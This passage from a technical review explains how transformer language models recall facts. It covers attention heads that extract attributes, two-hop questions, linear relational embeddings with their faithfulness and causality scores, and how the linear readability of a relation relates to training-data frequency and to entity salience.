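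The head reads the subject's state along $W_{OV}^\top u_t$, whereas the unembedding alone would read it along $u_t$. Training can align $W_{OV}^\top u_t$ with the direction that encodes the attribute. With the attention weight $A_{Ns}$ held fixed, the score is linear in the normalised state, so the head works like a linear probe.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) use attention heads as probes by setting a head's attention on the subject's last token to one and looking at which tokens the head promotes. One head in layer 21 of Pythia 2.8B promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer. For the Colosseum, it promotes "fight".

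The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the same for every prompt. When the relation comes after the subject, the relation can therefore change what a head takes from the subject only through the attention weight $A_{Ns}$, which is a single number. A layer with several heads can still select an attribute, for example if its sports head attends to the subject while its country head attends elsewhere. The layer's output is then a sum of the heads' matrices, weighted by attention and applied to the subject's state. This sum would be one linear map per relation if the weights depended only on the relation, but they also depend on the subject. For instance, a head in layer 22 that promotes only basketball attends strongly to Michael Jordan but less to athletes in other sports.

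Heads may also store some of the facts they extract. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's $W_{OV}$ by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a table of the tokens that the head promotes for each input token. In 30% of successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head's table had the attribute among the top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. The tables are approximate, because in a real run the heads receive enriched states instead of bare embeddings.

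### Adding up partly wrong answers

Pythia 2.8B completes "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", but its next choices include "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and Rome is connected to the Colosseum but isn't a country. Chughtai and colleagues explain such rankings by showing that many components use only part of the prompt. For 106 prompts covering ten relations, they calculated how much each component adds to each token's score at the last position. They also split every head's contribution by the tokens it attends to, and distinguished four sources:

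- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of the right answer's score from the subject as from the relation. They promote attributes of the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject.
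- Mixed heads draw on both parts of the prompt and favour the right answer.
- The feed-forward layers at the last position together promote many answers of the right kind, without favouring the right one.

Some invented scores show how these sources combine:

| Source | Italy | Albania | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
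| Feed-forward layers | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |

Italy has the highest total score by a clear margin, although only the mixed heads rank it first on their own. A softmax over the three words gives Italy a probability of 91%. The measured scores of one mixed head in layer 23 show the same kind of addition. The head adds 0.96 to Italy and 0.72 to Rome from the subject, and another 0.30 and 0.22 from the relation.

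Across all the prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score. Removing the direct contribution of any one of the four sources raised the loss for all eight relations tested. Removing that of the relation heads raised it by 710% for the country a landmark is in, but by only 11% for a food's main nutrient.

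Addition alone cannot answer every question. For Ana and Ben, it would leave Paris and Rome tied, as in the attention-only design of Nichani and colleagues. Separating the two cities requires the relation to change what the model extracts from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depends on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them for attributes related to countries. But addition is enough for their ten relations, because the answers for any one subject are of different kinds, such as an athlete's sport, league and country. Relations that share their possible answers would be a harder test.

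Chughtai and colleagues found similar types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. In Pythia 6.9B, however, some heads that attend only to the relation's tokens promote the right sport for each athlete. These heads stopped doing so when the relation's tokens could no longer attend to the subject, so those tokens must have picked up the sport earlier. Hochman and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 likewise suggest that other positions often use the subject's intermediate states.

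### Feed-forward layers after the heads

Decoding a component's output with the unembedding can miss part of what the component does. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue that this method suits only components that affect the prediction directly, because information that later layers use may not be visible when projected onto the vocabulary.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They found that a head in layer 9 attends to the country and copies its name to the last position, so "France" becomes readable there first. In layer 10, the feed-forward layer puts "Paris" ahead of "France". This effect is hard to see by decoding the feed-forward layer's output on its own, which gives neither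 word a noticeable probability.

To explain this, they approximated the layer's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming state, plus a constant vector. They projected the constant onto the plane that contains the unembedding vectors of "France" and "Paris", where its cosine similarity with the direction from France to Paris is 0.95. A random direction in a plane would come this close about one time in ten, so the figure is less striking than it looks. Each layer has the same constant for every country, so the constant can shift the output from countries towards capitals but can't determine whether the capital should be Paris or Berlin. The layer 9 head may determine this, because its matrix maps even the bare embeddings of countries to some capitals.

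The last layer then makes the right answer less likely. Its attention heads add common tokens such as "and", and its feed-forward layer moves the state towards a frequency-weighted average of the vocabulary. When Lv and colleagues suppressed both effects in GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. They found the same pattern in every model they tested, up to Llama-2 7B, and suggest that it protects the model from the large loss caused by a confident wrong answer.

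Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), searched for all the components a model needs for a given relation. They treated heads and feed-forward layers as nodes in a graph and deleted every connection whose removal hardly lowered the probability of the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, this left a circuit with less than 10% of the graph. On the facts used for the search, the circuit still ranked the right answer in the top ten 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model.

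On other facts with the same relations, the circuits did better than the full model on average (47% against 44%), but the results varied widely by relation. Success rose from 16% to 75% for the language of a country and fell from 93% to 13% for the colour inside a fruit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the deleted components had added noise. A simpler explanation for some of the gains is that the circuit promotes common answers to the relation, which may be enough to get a widely spoken language into the top ten.

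For "The official language of France is", they found a head in layer 14 that promotes "language" and another that attends to "France" and already promotes "French". "France" itself never becomes likely at the last position. They therefore think that the second head extracts the attribute, whereas the head that Lv and colleagues studied mainly passes on the subject. The same approach can explain some errors. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" become more likely in the early layers, but then a head in layer 15 extracts "Malaysian".

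Later measurements on Llama models also point to a larger role for feed-forward layers than Geva and colleagues found. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often each kind of layer, at the last position, had the model's answer as its top token. On questions that Llama 3 70B answered correctly, this happened in 48% of cases for feed-forward layers and 22% for attention. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 18% and 10%. But these questions chained two facts, and the older Pythia 6.9B showed the same imbalance, so the type of question may matter more than the age of the model.

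### Two-hop questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. This is a good test of the account so far, because the second lookup can start only after the first has finished. If lookups happen mainly in the early layers, the model may finish the first one too late to do the second.

Biran and colleagues wrote 82,020 such questions. For each model, they removed those it could answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since it might be using a shortcut. They looked for the intermediate answer by inserting hidden states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe an entity. In successful runs of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they found the intermediate answer (John Lennon in the example) at the position corresponding to "Imagine" in 46% of cases, first at layer 8.9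 on average. They found the final answer at the last position in 74% of cases, first at layer 13.5 on average.

They also collected questions that the model got wrong although it knew both facts. For these, the average layers were 11.9 and 17.2, which fits the idea that the first lookup finished too late. In two of the six models, however, the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

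Stronger evidence comes from back-patching, which means taking a hidden state from a later layer, putting it into an earlier layer at the same position, and running the model again from there. This gives the state another pass through layers that may contain the missing fact. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. These figures are upper limits, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. Even so, they suggest that later layers sometimes lack facts that earlier layers contain. The theorem on chained relations likewise implies that a model that doesn't write out the steps needs either larger vectors or extra copies of its facts.

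Some models answer such questions with no sign of an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 two-step tasks, using prompts with ten examples of inputs and final answers. When Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish antonym of an English word, the English antonym became readable before the answer, but the director never became readable when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate answer was present.

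The geometry of the embeddings predicted which tasks showed an intermediate answer. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that, when added to an input's embedding, gives the unembedding vector of its final answer. The better a single vector worked for a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate answer, with an $r^2$ of 0.65 across tasks. A more general linear map predicted the pattern less well.

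The correlation covers only 12 tasks, three of which translate antonyms into different languages. And fit was measured by cosine similarity, so a task could score well just because its answers have similar vectors, as birth years may. So the result doesn't show that the model answers by adding a fixed vector.

Larger models still fail at many questions even when they can answer both steps separately. On four of the tasks, the failure rate on such questions fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but did not improve between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the largest size. Reasoning models, which write intermediate text before answering, failed less often. The rate was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models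 in each pair also differ in their training.

### Recall with written reasoning

Writing out the intermediate answer also solves the problem of the late second lookup, because "John Lennon" then passes through the early layers as part of the input. More surprisingly, reasoning also helps with questions about a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that it helps models recall correct answers they could otherwise hardly reach, and identifies two causes. The extra computation helps regardless of what the reasoning tokens mean, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

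*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that their usual reasoning was not their best for recall. Reinforcement learning could improve it. Reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* found that a model is more likely to give a false final answer if it invents a related fact while reasoning.

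## Approximating one relation by a single affine map

The model uses many attention heads and feed-forward layers to get from the enriched state at "Davis" to the prediction of "trumpet", and the prediction depends nonlinearly on the subject's state. But for almost half of the relations in the best-known test, multiplying the subject's state by one matrix and adding one constant vector reproduces most of the model's answers.

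### Relations as learned matrices

The idea is older than transformers. In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton introduced linear relational embedding in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*. They represent each concept by a vector and each relation by a matrix $R$, so that multiplying the subject's vector $a$ by $R$ should give a vector close to the object's vector $b$. The method learns all the vectors and matrices from a list of facts by maximising the probability

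$$\frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_v e^{-\lVert Ra-v\rVert^2}}$$

where the sum runs over all known concepts. Simply minimising the distance between $Ra$ and $b$ would not work, because the method could shrink every vector to zero.

Arithmetic on a ten-hour clock has an exact solution in two dimensions. If the numbers 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The method found an equivalent solution from 70 of the 90 possible facts and answered the other 20 correctly. In a test on two small family trees with 112 facts, it also got all 12 facts left out of training right, even when these included both of a boy's aunts. Paccanaro and Hinton extended the method to trees and lists in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001).

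These vectors and matrices were built to be linear. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a language model trained only to predict text contains similar maps, which could also include a constant term.

### Deriving the map from the model's derivatives

Take a fixed relation, such as "plays the instrument". Let $s$ be the subject's hidden state after some layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final-layer state from which the model predicts the object. $F$ includes everything the model computes in between. Near an example subject $s_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

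$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0) - Js_0\big)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_0$, which has 4,096 rows and columns in GPT-J.

The expansion around Miles Davis might describe only Miles Davis. Hernandez and colleagues therefore average over eight example subjects:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

Each example's prompt starts with the other seven facts, so that the model is likely to continue with the object rather than another plausible word. The average is a good estimate if the model's deviations from a single affine map cancel out across subjects, both in value and in slope. For most relations, using more than five examples improved the results only slightly.

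The finished linear relational embedding (LRE) has one more parameter, a number $\beta$ that scales the slope:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The model's final normalisation and unembedding then convert this vector into an answer. Unlike a probe, the map is not trained to produce particular objects.

### What β corrects

With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the plain average of the eight expansions. But $W$ underestimates how much the final state changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues measured the true change along the path between pairs of subjects. On average, it was 2.5 times the predicted change for an athlete's sport and 4.2 times for a country's capital. They attribute the underestimate to normalisation. The model rescales the subject's state before using it, and rescales the final state before predicting a token, so a Jacobian can give the correct direction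 of a change but the wrong size.

To see why this matters, rewrite the map for $\beta = 1$:

$$Ws + b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} F(s_i) + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first sum is the average final state of the eight examples, and only the second sum depends on the subject $s$. Rohweder and colleagues point out that if the second sum is too small, the average dominates and the map gives much the same object for every subject.

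A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that the final state has two numbers, the score of "guitar" and the score of "trumpet", and that most of the example musicians play the guitar. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_{\text{Davis}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_{\text{Hendrix}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

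Then $W s_{\text{Davis}} = (0.5,\, 1.5)$, which favours the trumpet, and $W s_{\text{Hendrix}} = (1.5,\, 0.5)$, which favours the guitar. Adding the constant gives these scores:

| $\beta$ | Davis: guitar, trumpet | Hendrix: guitar, trumpet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.5**, 2.5 | **4.5**, 1.5 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | **6**, 2 |
| 3 | 4.5, **5.5** | **7.5**, 2.5 |

At $\beta = 1$, the map predicts guitar for both Davis and Hendrix. Once $\beta$ exceeds 2, it predicts trumpet for Davis and still predicts guitar for Hendrix. Multiplying the whole output by 3 would not have corrected the prediction for Davis, because that leaves the ranking unchanged.

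The affine map's average agreement with GPT-J was 17% at $\beta = 0$, where only the constant term remains, 43% at $\beta = 1$ and 59% at $\beta = 2.25$. It fell to 52% at $\beta = 5$. Hernandez and colleagues use $\beta = 2.25$ for every relation in GPT-J.

Rohweder and colleagues define the constant with $\beta J_i s_i$ in place of $J_i s_i$. Their $\beta$ scales only the difference between the subject and the examples, while the original also scales the part of $Ws$ that all subjects have in common. The two versions agree only at $\beta = 1$. Even at $\beta = 3$, the subject's term in the open model OLMo-3-7B was shorter than the constant, at about 0.8 times its length for two relations about countries and 0.4 to 0.6 times for two about athletes. The subject's term was still essential, because the constant alone didn't give the right capital for any of 22 countries.

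### Two tests: predicting and editing

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model rank the same token first. It measures whether the LRE agrees with the model, not whether the answer is true, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model answered correctly. They compared only the first token of each object, as is usual in this research.

A map could pass this test by picking up information that the model itself ignores. The causality score therefore tests whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. Suppose that the model predicts the object from the final state $o$, and we want it to give the object of another subject, whose final state is $o'$. If the LRE is accurate, the subject's state has to change by

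$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{\beta}\, W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In the example with $\beta = 3$, Davis's final state is (4.5, 5.5) and Hendrix's is (7.5, 2.5), so $o' - o = (3, -3)$. Applying $W^{-1}$ and dividing by 3 gives $\Delta s = (-1, 1)$, which turns Davis's state into exactly Hendrix's. In practice, larger edits worked better, so Hernandez and colleagues leave out the division by $\beta$.

To compute $\Delta s$, the edit inverts only the directions that $W$ stretches most, between 17 and 243 of the 4,096 depending on the relation, and ignores the rest. An exact inverse would amplify noise in the other directions. If $W$ shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, the inverse magnifies any noise in that direction by 100. $\Delta s$ is then added to the subject's state, and the model finishes its computation as usual. The causality score is the share of edits after which the new object is the model's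 top prediction.

### Results for 47 relations

In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations, but it varied enormously. These are some of the averages over 24 random choices of examples:

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
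| Athlete → sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician → instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person → father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Guessing can't easily explain the scores for capitals and past tenses, since these relations have dozens of possible answers. The 80% score for the gender associated with a first name is less impressive because there are only two possible answers. For company CEOs, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The researchers suggest that the model uses a more complicated, nonlinear computation when the answer could be any of a very large number of people or companies.

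The wording of the prompt hardly mattered for the four relations tested. Across four ways of asking for a capital, faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87%. The map also worked about as well on subject states taken from prompts containing only the subject, which fits the evidence that models load many of a subject's attributes before the prompt specifies which one is needed.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. Editing is the easier task because it uses the difference between two final states, so the constant $b$ cancels out, and because the full model then computes the answer, including any nonlinear steps. The edited model also continued the text fluently. After an edit to the state at "Siri", GPT-J attributed the assistant to Google and went on to mention Google Maps.

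Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality, with a correlation of 0.84. For this comparison, Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of inverted directions separately for each relation to maximise causality. When they maximised faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74. They had picked $\beta = 2.25$ because it made the two scores agree best, though every value they tried between 1.75 and 2.5 gave a correlation of at least 0.80.

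The LRE edits worked nearly as well as replacing the original subject's whole hidden state with the other subject's, which Hernandez and colleagues used as an upper bound. The success of the two methods followed a similar pattern across layers. Inserting the final state $o'$ or the new object's unembedding vector at the subject did not reproduce this pattern, so the LRE edit does more than write the answer into the subject's state.

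The relations that an affine map approximates well in GPT-J tend to be the ones it approximates well in other models. Across relations, faithfulness in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with faithfulness in GPT-2 XL and at 0.71 with faithfulness in LLaMA-13B. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness of 88% for capitals, 7% for fathers and 5% for CEOs, almost the same as in GPT-J. Faithfulness for other relations was much higher in the newer model, such as 80% for a landmark's country, compared with 36% in GPT-J. Some of this improvement may come from the procedure, because Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the layer for each relation using the same subjects on which they scored the map.

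In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the maps from eight examples and got a lower average score for GPT-J, 41%. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true object, so the model's own errors also lowered the score.

### Simpler maps and trained probes

To find out which parts of the map are necessary, Hernandez and colleagues compared it with four alternatives:

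- The identity map applies the unembedding directly to the subject's state. This method is known as the logit lens.
- Translation adds one fixed vector, the average difference between the final state and the subject's state in the examples.
- Linear regression fits a map to the eight pairs of subject states and final states.
- The last alternative uses the same Jacobian method, but starts from the subject's raw token embedding instead of its enriched state.

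The LRE was the most faithful method for all four types of relation in the dataset. The identity map and translation performed poorly, which shows that the matrix matters. Using raw embeddings also performed poorly, which shows that the map relies on what the early layers add and not only on the spelling of the name.

The comparison with regression is less conclusive, because eight pairs determine a map in at most eight of 4,096 directions, while each Jacobian describes the model's response in all of them. A probe with more training data can do better than the LRE. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to match a model's own answers to questions about sentences, such as which tense a sentence is in. In Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, the probes could reproduce answers about tense that an LRE could not. The LRE came close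 to the probes only on whether a statement was true. However, the two methods needed different prompts, and with the LRE's prompts the models sometimes favoured one answer regardless of the sentence. The questions also concerned properties of whole sentences, so the result may not carry over to facts about a named subject. Still, it is a reason not to treat a low LRE score as proof that no linear map exists.

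### Why faithfulness drops in later layers

The map works only if the subject's state comes from the right layer. In GPT-J, the map from an athlete to their sport works from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness drops sharply. Faithfulness rises and falls in a similar way for many other relations.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the state describes the subject in the early and middle layers, but that in later layers information for predicting the next word may displace the subject's attributes. In "LeBron James plays basketball", the word after the name is "plays", and predicting it doesn't require "basketball". To test this explanation, they removed the words that express the relation and wrote prompts such as "LeBron James basketball", in which the object directly follows the name. Faithfulness then kept improving into the later layers.

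The work on extraction suggests another possible explanation for the same result. Attention heads in the middle and upper layers copy the attribute to the end of the prompt. After that, changes to the subject's state hardly affect the answer, so the Jacobian is small even if the attribute is still there. When the object directly follows the name, the model predicts it from the subject's last token, whose state therefore affects the answer up to the final layer. The experiment thus does not distinguish between the model erasing the attribute and having merely finished copying it.

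### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also apply LREs to hidden states in prompts that don't ask about the LRE's relation, a method they call the attribute lens. In the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports yields basketball, which Bradley played professionally, and the lens for universities yields Princeton, where he studied. The logit lens, by comparison, shows only what the model is about to write next.

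This is the readout that often recovered the true object after GPT-J had read a falsehood twice. Hernandez and colleagues also tested it on an equally large set of prompts that state the falsehood once and add the instruction to repeat it exactly:

| Prompt | True object first in the model's output | True object first through the lens | Among the top three through the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 71% |
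| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 78% |

The true object still ranked among the output's top two in 33% of the prompts with a repeated falsehood and 17% of those with an instruction. The lens recovers the true object far more often, so it could help detect when a model's output contradicts a fact the model has stored. But the lens needs a separate map for each relation, and it would be little use for relations such as company CEOs, where the map fails even on ordinary prompts.

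### One direction for each object

An LRE maps a subject to an object. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, invert it to find a direction for a single relation and object, such as "located in France". They subtract the constant from the object's state, apply the low-rank inverse of $W$, average over examples and scale the result to length one. To classify Paris by country, they take the dot product of its hidden state with each country's direction and choose the country with the largest result.

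Since only the direction matters, they can drop $\beta$. The unembedding also no longer has to decode the vector, so they take the object's state from an earlier layer (layer 21 in Llama-2 7B) instead of the last one, and average over all the object's tokens so that names with the same first token can be told apart.

They compared these directions with a support vector machine, which is a trained linear classifier, and with the average hidden state of the subjects that share an object:

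| Method | Llama-2 7B: accuracy | Llama-2 7B: causality | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted LRE | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Inverted LRE, last layer and first token only | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average of states | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The accuracy advantage over the support vector machine was not statistically significant in GPT-J, but the other three advantages were. Inverting about 200 of the 4,096 directions gave the best results in Llama-2 7B, so most of $W$ seems to be noise for this purpose.

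These scores can't be compared directly with those of Hernandez and colleagues. Chanin and colleagues edit the subject at every layer instead of one, and count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if neither ranks first. They also exclude relations that pair each subject with its own object, because computing a direction for an object requires at least one training subject with that object. This excludes easy relations such as capitals, but also some on which the LRE does worst.

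### Word forms need almost no constant

The original embedding of Paccanaro and Hinton had neither a constant nor a $\beta$. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether $Ws$ alone is enough in a transformer. They used a collection of word pairs that includes word forms ("child" and "children"), word meanings and general knowledge, and obtained these averages for GPT-J:

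| Relations | $Ws$ alone | With constant and $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| All others | 40% | 61% |

Adding only a constant vector, without the matrix, failed on word forms but did fairly well on many of the other relations. Llama-7B showed the same division. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, $Ws$ alone reached 56% and the full map reached 68%. For the typical colour of things, $Ws$ alone reached 19% and the full map reached 70%.

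This makes sense because the constant is the same for every subject, so it can only raise the scores of a whole group of answers, such as colours. That helps when the answers are all of one kind and differ from the subjects, as colours differ from objects. But the plural of "child" is specific to "child" and close to it in meaning, so nearly all the information must come from the subject's own state.

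First-token scoring may also overstate accuracy on word forms. "Happiness" can begin with the same token as "happy", so a map that only repeats the start of the subject may count as correct. Xia and Kalita checked the top predictions of $Ws$ for three relations, including plurals and nouns ending in "-ness". All 42 plural predictions were full plural forms, including irregular ones. Only 7 of the 48 "-ness" predictions were complete nouns, and 35 were just the stem. The evidence for a purely linear map is therefore strong for plurals but weak for "-ness" nouns.

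## Why some relations can be read linearly and others cannot

In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. Such gaps could come from the training data, what the subject's hidden state contains, the number of possible answers, or how researchers construct the linear map.

### Frequency in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations occur in the same training sequence. For OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose training data is public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens in training order, which gave them the count for each pair up to each of eight checkpoints. They built new LREs at every checkpoint. For GPT-J, they had only the total counts.

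They judged the maps mainly by the causality score, because faithfulness can be misleading early in training, when a model often outputs the same token for every subject. A map that repeats this token counts as faithful.

Across relations, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occur together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Average causality exceeded 90% once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training they reached these counts, and relations with common enough pairs already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of training. Some relations below these thresholds also had good maps.

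Causality correlated less strongly with the model's accuracy (0.74) than with co-occurrence. This suggests that better recall of common facts does not fully explain why their relations have good maps. A model can also learn a relation without a single affine map describing it well. In one exceptional case, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average.

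Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, since that would require retraining models on data with altered frequencies. A small test by Rohweder and colleagues within one relation is also consistent with a link to frequency. The map for capitals was right for 7 of 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of 13 added countries, which are rarer in text.

Which frequency matters most is less clear. When Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in OLMo 3's training data, faithfulness correlated at 0.57 with object frequency, 0.46 with pair frequency and only 0.14 with subject frequency. The two studies differ in their models, choice of relations, counting methods and the outcome being predicted, which is causality in one and faithfulness in the other.

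### Estimating a model's training data

If better maps correlate with more frequent facts, we should be able to learn something about a developer's unpublished training data by measuring the maps. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to estimate how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training data. Its inputs were the LRE scores and the probability the language model assigns to the right answer. They tested it on relations left out of its training and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

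The forest was right for about 70% of objects. Without the LRE scores, it did little better than guessing. When trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, it was right for 65% of objects, compared with 42% using only the model's probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. When trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, it was right for 49%, compared with 41% for both alternatives.

For subject-object pairs, the method hardly beat guessing the average count, because most pair counts lie close to it. This is despite pair counts having the strongest correlation with causality. Individual estimates can also be badly wrong. The method estimated 3.0 million occurrences for Australia, where the true count was 3.6 million, but 970,000 for the constellation Boötes, where it was 2,817. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother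 and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

### Prominence in the subject's state

Frequency describes the training data and leaves open what differs inside the model. Rohweder and colleagues propose that a relation is easy to read linearly if its answer is salient, meaning that the subject's state already favours it before the prompt names any relation. They measure this with a readout called the entity lens. To find how salient "Paris" is for France, it works as follows:

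1. Choose reference entities of the same type, here other countries, and give the model the prompt "[entity] is known for" for each of them.
2. For each reference entity $i$, take the Jacobian $J_i$ from its hidden state $s_i$ after layer 17, about halfway through OLMo-3-7B, to the final state.
3. Apply the Jacobians to the difference between the state $s$ for France and the reference states, and average the results:

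$$\mathrm{lens}(s) = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[J_i\,(s - s_i)\big]$$

4. Use the unembedding to rank every token in the vocabulary, and find the rank of "Paris", the model's own answer when a separate prompt asks for the capital.

This is the subject-dependent part of an LRE, computed with a neutral prompt. The lens uses no examples of the relation and no constant term that could favour capitals. These are some of the results, with the median rank taken over a relation's subjects:

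| Relation | Subjects per object | Median rank of the answer | Faithfulness of the LRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |
| Country → capital | 1.0 | 7 | 88% |
| Athlete → sport | 64 | 17 | 95% |
| Landmark → continent | 189 | 270 | 92% |
| Person → father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7% |
| Person → university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59% |
| Country → currency | 1.3 | 31,000 | 40% |
| Company → CEO | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5% |

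Across 28 relations, the lens score and faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.74. Leaving out any one type of subject, such as people, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the group controlled for the number of subjects per object and for the answer token's probability after generic text. That probability did not predict faithfulness at all, so frequent answer tokens don't explain the result.

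To check the lens, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject and recorded whether the object appeared in the text. A city's country appeared in 96% of cases and a person's father in 11%. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the true object in its top five.

Subtracting the reference states removes whatever the subject shares with them. This picks out what is distinctive about an entity, but it can also remove the answer when the references share it. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the references were not French and 665 when they all were. A version without the subtraction gave ranks of 64 and 55, and its correlation with faithfulness was slightly higher, at 0.77.

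The lens has a clear advantage over simpler readouts in OLMo-3-7B but not in every model. The table compares its correlation with faithfulness to that of the logit lens, with and without subtracting the average reference state from the subject's state:

| Model | Entity lens | Logit lens | Logit lens after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
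| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | **0.79** | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | **0.47** | 0.20 |

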